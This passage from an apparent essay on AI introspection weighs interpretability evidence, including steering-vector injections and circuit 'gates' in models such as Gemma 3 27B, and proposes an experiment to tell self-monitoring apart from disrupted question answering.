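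They conclude that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding whether it has desires. The claim that access isn't sufficient also applies well to introspection. Macar's circuit shows how an injection weakens the model's default "no", and interventions on the gates give causal evidence for this. But the same wiring could belong to a monitor of the model's own processing or to a question-answering mechanism that the injection disrupts. We would need to observe a wider range of behaviour to tell which description fits better.

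The claim that internal access isn't necessary looks less secure here. Pearson-Vogel and her colleagues found a strong "yes" in the middle of a model that answered "no", and someone who saw only its answers to the plain question would have missed it. Friedman and Duede do want researchers to study models' internals, but in combination with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

This is closer to Singh's position than it first appears. Singh and colleagues describe further evidence that would strengthen a claim of introspection, and much of it is behavioural. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to several kinds of abnormality, not just to steering vectors. The model should also use that state for other purposes, for example by hedging its factual answers while the state is active. By the first standard, a detector that responds to manipulative prompts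 as well as injections might be a better candidate for self-monitoring than one that responds only to injections.

Researchers could test this in Gemma 3 27B, since Macar's group has identified its gates and Singh's group has prompts that make it report injections that never happened. They could return the gates to their normal values while the model processes those prompts. If the false reports stopped, the same gates would be involved in responding to both the prompts and real injections, and researchers could then test whether the gates also affect how cautiously the model answers ordinary questions. If the false reports continued, the prompts must be producing "yes" through another mechanism, and Gemma's confusion between the two would be weaker evidence about how it detects real injections.
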